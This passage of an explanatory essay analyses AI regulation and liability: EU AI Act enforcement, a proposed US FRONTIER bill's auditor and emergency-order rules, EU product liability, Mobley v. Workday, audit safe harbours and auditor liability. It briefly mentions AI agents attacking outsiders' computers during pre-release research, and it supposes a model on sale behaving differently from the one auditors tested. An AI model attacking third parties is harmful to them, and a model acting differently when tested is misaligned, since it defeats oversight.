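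As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against anyone under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that proceedings could open in December or January.

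The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's power to act may depend largely on whether the models were already on the market, because the exemption ends at that point.

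The exemption makes sense for an ordinary experiment, which affects nobody outside the laboratory, but much less sense for an agent that attacks a stranger's computers. If the lawyers are right, an agent could break into a hospital's records the day before the agent is released without breaching the Act, and the hospital would have to rely on criminal law and an ordinary claim for damages.

### Orders against B and C

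From December 2027, a market surveillance authority that finds B's tool in breach of the rules can give B at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. B must do so for every customer in the EU, not just C. The Act also applies the safeguards of general market surveillance law, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment first (text from ai-act-law.eu).

B can rewrite its instructions to the model in fifteen working days, but it probably can't fix a bias in the model itself in that time, because only A can retrain the model. Until A does, B might have to switch off the ranking and let C's recruiters read CVs in the order they arrived. If B does too little, the authority can provisionally ban the tool in its own country. If neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other member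 states must restrict the tool too.

The maximum fine depends on the breach. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* puts it at €15 million or 3% of turnover for developers and deployers that neglect their duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. Large companies face the higher figure and small ones the lower. If B's turnover were €4 million, its maximum fine for neglecting its duties would be €120,000, less than a thorough bias test might cost. Losing the right to sell the tool is therefore a much greater threat to a small vendor than the fine.

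An order to correct the tool doesn't by itself require C to reconsider the people it has already turned down. An authority could ask C to do so voluntarily, and C could use its logs, if it had kept them, to find whom to contact.

### Deadlines in the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill, which isn't law, would set deadlines for the largest American developers to respond to their licensed auditor. Suppose the auditor gives a developer, A, a critical report on its safety measures on 1 March. A would have 14 days, until 15 March, to tell the auditor in writing what it has done or will do about each recommendation. The auditor would then have 7 days, until 22 March if A used all its time, to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. A would have to send the government a summary of the findings and the auditor's opinion by 31 March, 30 days after getting the report.

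| Step | After a regular report | After a supplementary report on new information |
|---|---|---|
| A tells the auditor what it will do | 14 days | 7 days |
| The auditor judges A's answer | 7 days after the answer | 7 days after the answer |
| A reports to the government | 30 days after receiving the report | 21 days after receiving the report |

These deadlines all apply to paperwork. A developer could meet them by promising to fix a weakness next year, even if the auditor called the promise inadequate. The U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't expressly require a developer to carry out the recommendations, but it directs the Under Secretary of Commerce to write rules on when correction is mandatory. The effect of an adverse report would depend on those rules.

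A company that misses a deadline could be fined up to $1 million for each day of delay. For a company that only just counts as "very large", with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the maximum fine would be more than a fifth of its average daily revenue of about $4.6 million. The fine would matter much less to the leading laboratories, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order them to comply.

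An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to act faster, referring the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. The bill doesn't set a deadline for reaching it, so an auditor with worrying but incomplete results could spend weeks on further tests before the 72 hours began.

### Emergency orders and courts

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use, either after such a referral or on the government's own initiative. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if there wasn't time.

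A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to rule on the request within another 30. To keep the restriction in place beyond the provisional order, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed with new findings each time, so a model could stay suspended for as long as the danger lasted.

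The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless otherwise specified, later models trained largely on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under another name. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final, so A could lose its main product for more than six weeks on the Secretary's preliminary judgement. The hearing before the order became final wouldn't be fully independent, because the official who issued the order, or someone that official chose, would run it. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

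Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. A judge would see the evidence before the developer lost anything, which matters if an administration might punish companies it dislikes. But the model would stay available during the court case, and an attacker needs only a few days. The government might also have to present classified evidence to a judge who has never seen a model evaluation.

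To guard against abuse, the FRONTIER bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the developer could have asked a court to strike down the export controls of June 2026 if they had rested on that ground.

A combination seems better than either version. The Secretary could stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after a week or two unless a judge extended it. Temporary restraining orders in American courts already work this way. A judge can issue one within hours, and it normally expires after 14 days if the other side hasn't been heard. The public would get quick protection, and A wouldn't have to wait six weeks for an independent review of the evidence.

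### Compensation for injuries in the EU

Neither regime compensates anyone. For injuries, the EU's main answer is the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A developer can be liable under it without having been careless, as long as the product was defective. (Free and open-source software that someone supplies outside a commercial activity is exempt.)

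Hiring rarely injures anyone, so suppose that C is a hospital and that B also sells it a tool, built on A's model, for checking drug doses. The tool overlooks a tenfold overdose and a patient is harmed. Several companies might have to pay:

- **B**, as the manufacturer of the tool.
- **A**, if its model is a defective component that made the tool defective. A can defend itself by showing that the defect came from B's design or instructions.
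- **An importer or EU representative**, if B is based outside the EU. If the patient can't identify anyone responsible in the EU, a distributor that doesn't name its supplier within a month can be liable too.
- **C**, only if it substantially modified the tool outside B's control before putting it into service. Otherwise, the patient would sue C under national rules on medical negligence.

If both A and B are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can sort out their shares later. Neither can use its terms of sale to exclude liability to the patient.

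The patient must prove that the tool was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A patient without access to B's records could find it nearly impossible to prove this about an AI system, so the directive helps in two ways.

First, a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order B to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If B refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective. Suppose B has test results showing that the tool misses one overdose in fifty. Withholding them wouldn't protect B, because the court would then presume a defect anyway. B could still try to rebut the presumption, but without the documents it withheld.

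Second, the court must presume a defect if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. An authority's finding that B never tested the tool properly could therefore greatly help the patient's case. The court can also presume that the tool was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. These rules make it more important for B to keep good audit records, because those records may be its best defence.

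The old directive still applies if B put the tool on the market before the deadline. But a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring the tool under the new rules.

### Discrimination is left out

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or to data they don't use for work. According to its preamble, discrimination, privacy violations and pure economic loss don't trigger liability on their own. An applicant whom B's tool unfairly ranks 400th therefore has no claim under the directive unless the rejection causes harm such as diagnosed depression, and it would be hard to prove that the ranking caused it.

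A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on someone's fault, including discrimination claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

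This leaves an applicant in the EU with existing equality law, which mainly targets the employer. If the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, C has to prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer doesn't have to tell a rejected applicant whom it hired, but that refusing to give any information may count as one of those facts. Answering only that "the software decided" could therefore count against C.

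C could then try to recover the money from B if their contract allows it. The applicant may find it harder to sue B directly, since that depends on national law, and harder still to sue A. A could therefore be the last to pay for the bias, even though it knows the most about it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American case tests whether an applicant can sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California.

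American discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and can also cover employers' agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it didn't find workers for employers. But she let the plaintiff, Mobley, argue that Workday was an agent of employers. He alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others, a job employers traditionally give to their own staff. The judge distinguished this from a spreadsheet that only sorts applicants by criteria the employer has chosen.

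Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case depended on whether the software had unequal effects. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. This group could be very large. Workday told the court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was an agent.

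B should worry about this reasoning if C's recruiters read only the CVs that B's tool ranks highly, because the tool then makes many of the rejections. B would have a better defence if the recruiters read every CV and treated the ranking as one opinion. C remains responsible in every version of the case. A looks safer than B because no employer has delegated any part of a hiring decision to it.

| | Patient injured by a defective tool, EU | Applicant suffers discrimination, EU | Applicant suffers discrimination, US |
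|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Liable if its model caused the defect | Hard to sue | Hard to sue unless it takes part in the screening |
| **B** | Liable as the manufacturer | Depends on national law, or on its contract with C | Possibly liable as C's agent |
| **C** | Liable if it was negligent or substantially modified the tool | Main defendant | Liable as the employer |

An applicant rejected by 100 employers would have trouble showing a pattern at any one of them, but could sue the vendor, whose records might show a pattern across all of them. Private cases like this one matter more now that American federal agencies have been retreating from claims based on unequal effects.

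### Should a passed audit protect a company?

Suppose an independent auditor tests B's tool in March and finds nothing wrong, but in September an applicant shows that the tool discriminated all along. A "safe harbour" would protect B from some or all liability because the tool passed the audit. Ohio has a law of this type for data breaches, which gives a business a defence against customers' lawsuits if its security programme follows a recognised standard.

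A safe harbour would encourage companies to have audits that no law requires, and it might make them more open with their auditors. Without one, a company's lawyers may advise against looking for bias, since a report that finds some could help an applicant win in court. Companies also want to know in advance what they must do, and it can seem unfair to punish one that did everything the authorities asked.

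But a safe harbour makes a clean report much more valuable, and companies usually choose their own auditors. If B expected to pay €2 million in damages over the next few years, and passing an audit removed that cost, B could pay a lenient auditor €500,000 instead of €100,000 and still save well over €1 million. The polluting plants in Gujarat had a similar reason to prefer lenient auditors.

The protection could also extend well beyond what the auditor examined. An auditor might have checked sex and ethnicity but not age, or checked a version of the tool that B has since replaced. With a safe harbour, the applicant would bear the loss despite having had no say in choosing the auditor or the tests.

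Current law mostly treats a passed audit as evidence. Under the new Product Liability Directive, breaking a safety rule creates a presumption against the developer, but obeying the rules doesn't create one in its favour. The developer escapes liability only if the legal requirements caused the defect. American courts also generally accept that a product can comply with safety regulations and still be defective. A pass doesn't bind regulators either, since under the European Commission's text of the AI Act, authorities must act against a risky system even if it complies. The FRONTIER bill wouldn't give developers a safe harbour.

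Treating the audit as evidence lets a court give it the weight it deserves. A recent audit with full access, by an auditor the regulator chose, should help B a lot, while a two-year-old audit by a consultancy that B chose, based on B's own summary, should hardly help at all. A court can also consider whether B fixed what the auditor found.

Under this approach, companies would still fear that honest testing will produce evidence against them. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by lowering fines for a company that finds a problem through an audit, reports it promptly and corrects it. That would reward B for looking for bias without reducing the compensation it owes the applicants.

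### Should people be able to sue the auditor?

The FRONTIER bill would protect licensed auditors far more than developers. If a model that an auditor had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue the auditor only over death or serious physical injury, and only for "willful misconduct", a standard borrowed from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and they couldn't demand the auditor's documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An auditor that acted consistently with the bill and the government's rules couldn't be guilty of willful misconduct.

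The exception doesn't cover property. If an AI system wiped out $5 billion in bank records without hurting anyone, the banks couldn't sue the auditor even if they could prove it had lied. The government could still revoke the auditor's licence.

The main argument for giving auditors immunity is financial. Suppose a licensed auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of having to pay $10 billion after a disaster. Its expected loss would be $10 million a year, twice its fee. No small firm could survive such a judgement, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. The few firms willing to take the work might then write such cautious reports that nobody could tell which dangers were serious. It also makes more sense to sue the developer that caused the harm than the auditor that failed to notice it.

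However, this is a better argument for capping damages than for near-total immunity. Germany, for example, caps the damages that financial auditors owe for ordinary negligence. A licensed AI auditor could be required to carry insurance and be liable for up to a multiple of its fees, with no cap if it lied. The auditor would then have a financial reason to be careful, and victims would have a reason to investigate its work. Oddly, the firm that does the simpler yearly compliance audit gets no immunity, so it could face more lawsuits than the firm that judges whether a model is safe.

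The PIP breast implant scandal shows what happens when victims can sue a certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system and inspected it regularly. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. The company went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, which argued that PIP had deceived it too.

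One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her case through the German courts, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. The court answered in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the products or read the company's business records. But if it has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court said that national law governs when a careless notified body must pay damages.

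Schmitt lost because the German courts did not find that TÜV Rheinland had ignored any such evidence. French courts disagreed with one another for years, and in 2021 the appeal court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Women with the same implants could therefore get different results in different countries, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

These cases suggest a workable duty for AI auditors. An auditor can't check everything, and a determined developer may fool it. But if A's answers contradict its logs, or the model on sale behaves differently from the one the auditor tested, the auditor should have to investigate and should be liable if it doesn't. Under the FRONTIER bill, victims could hardly ever enforce such a duty. In the EU, national courts could apply it to the notified bodies that assess AI, and these bodies must normally carry liability insurance.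 The duty wouldn't help C's applicants, because B assesses its own hiring tool and they have no outside certifier to sue.
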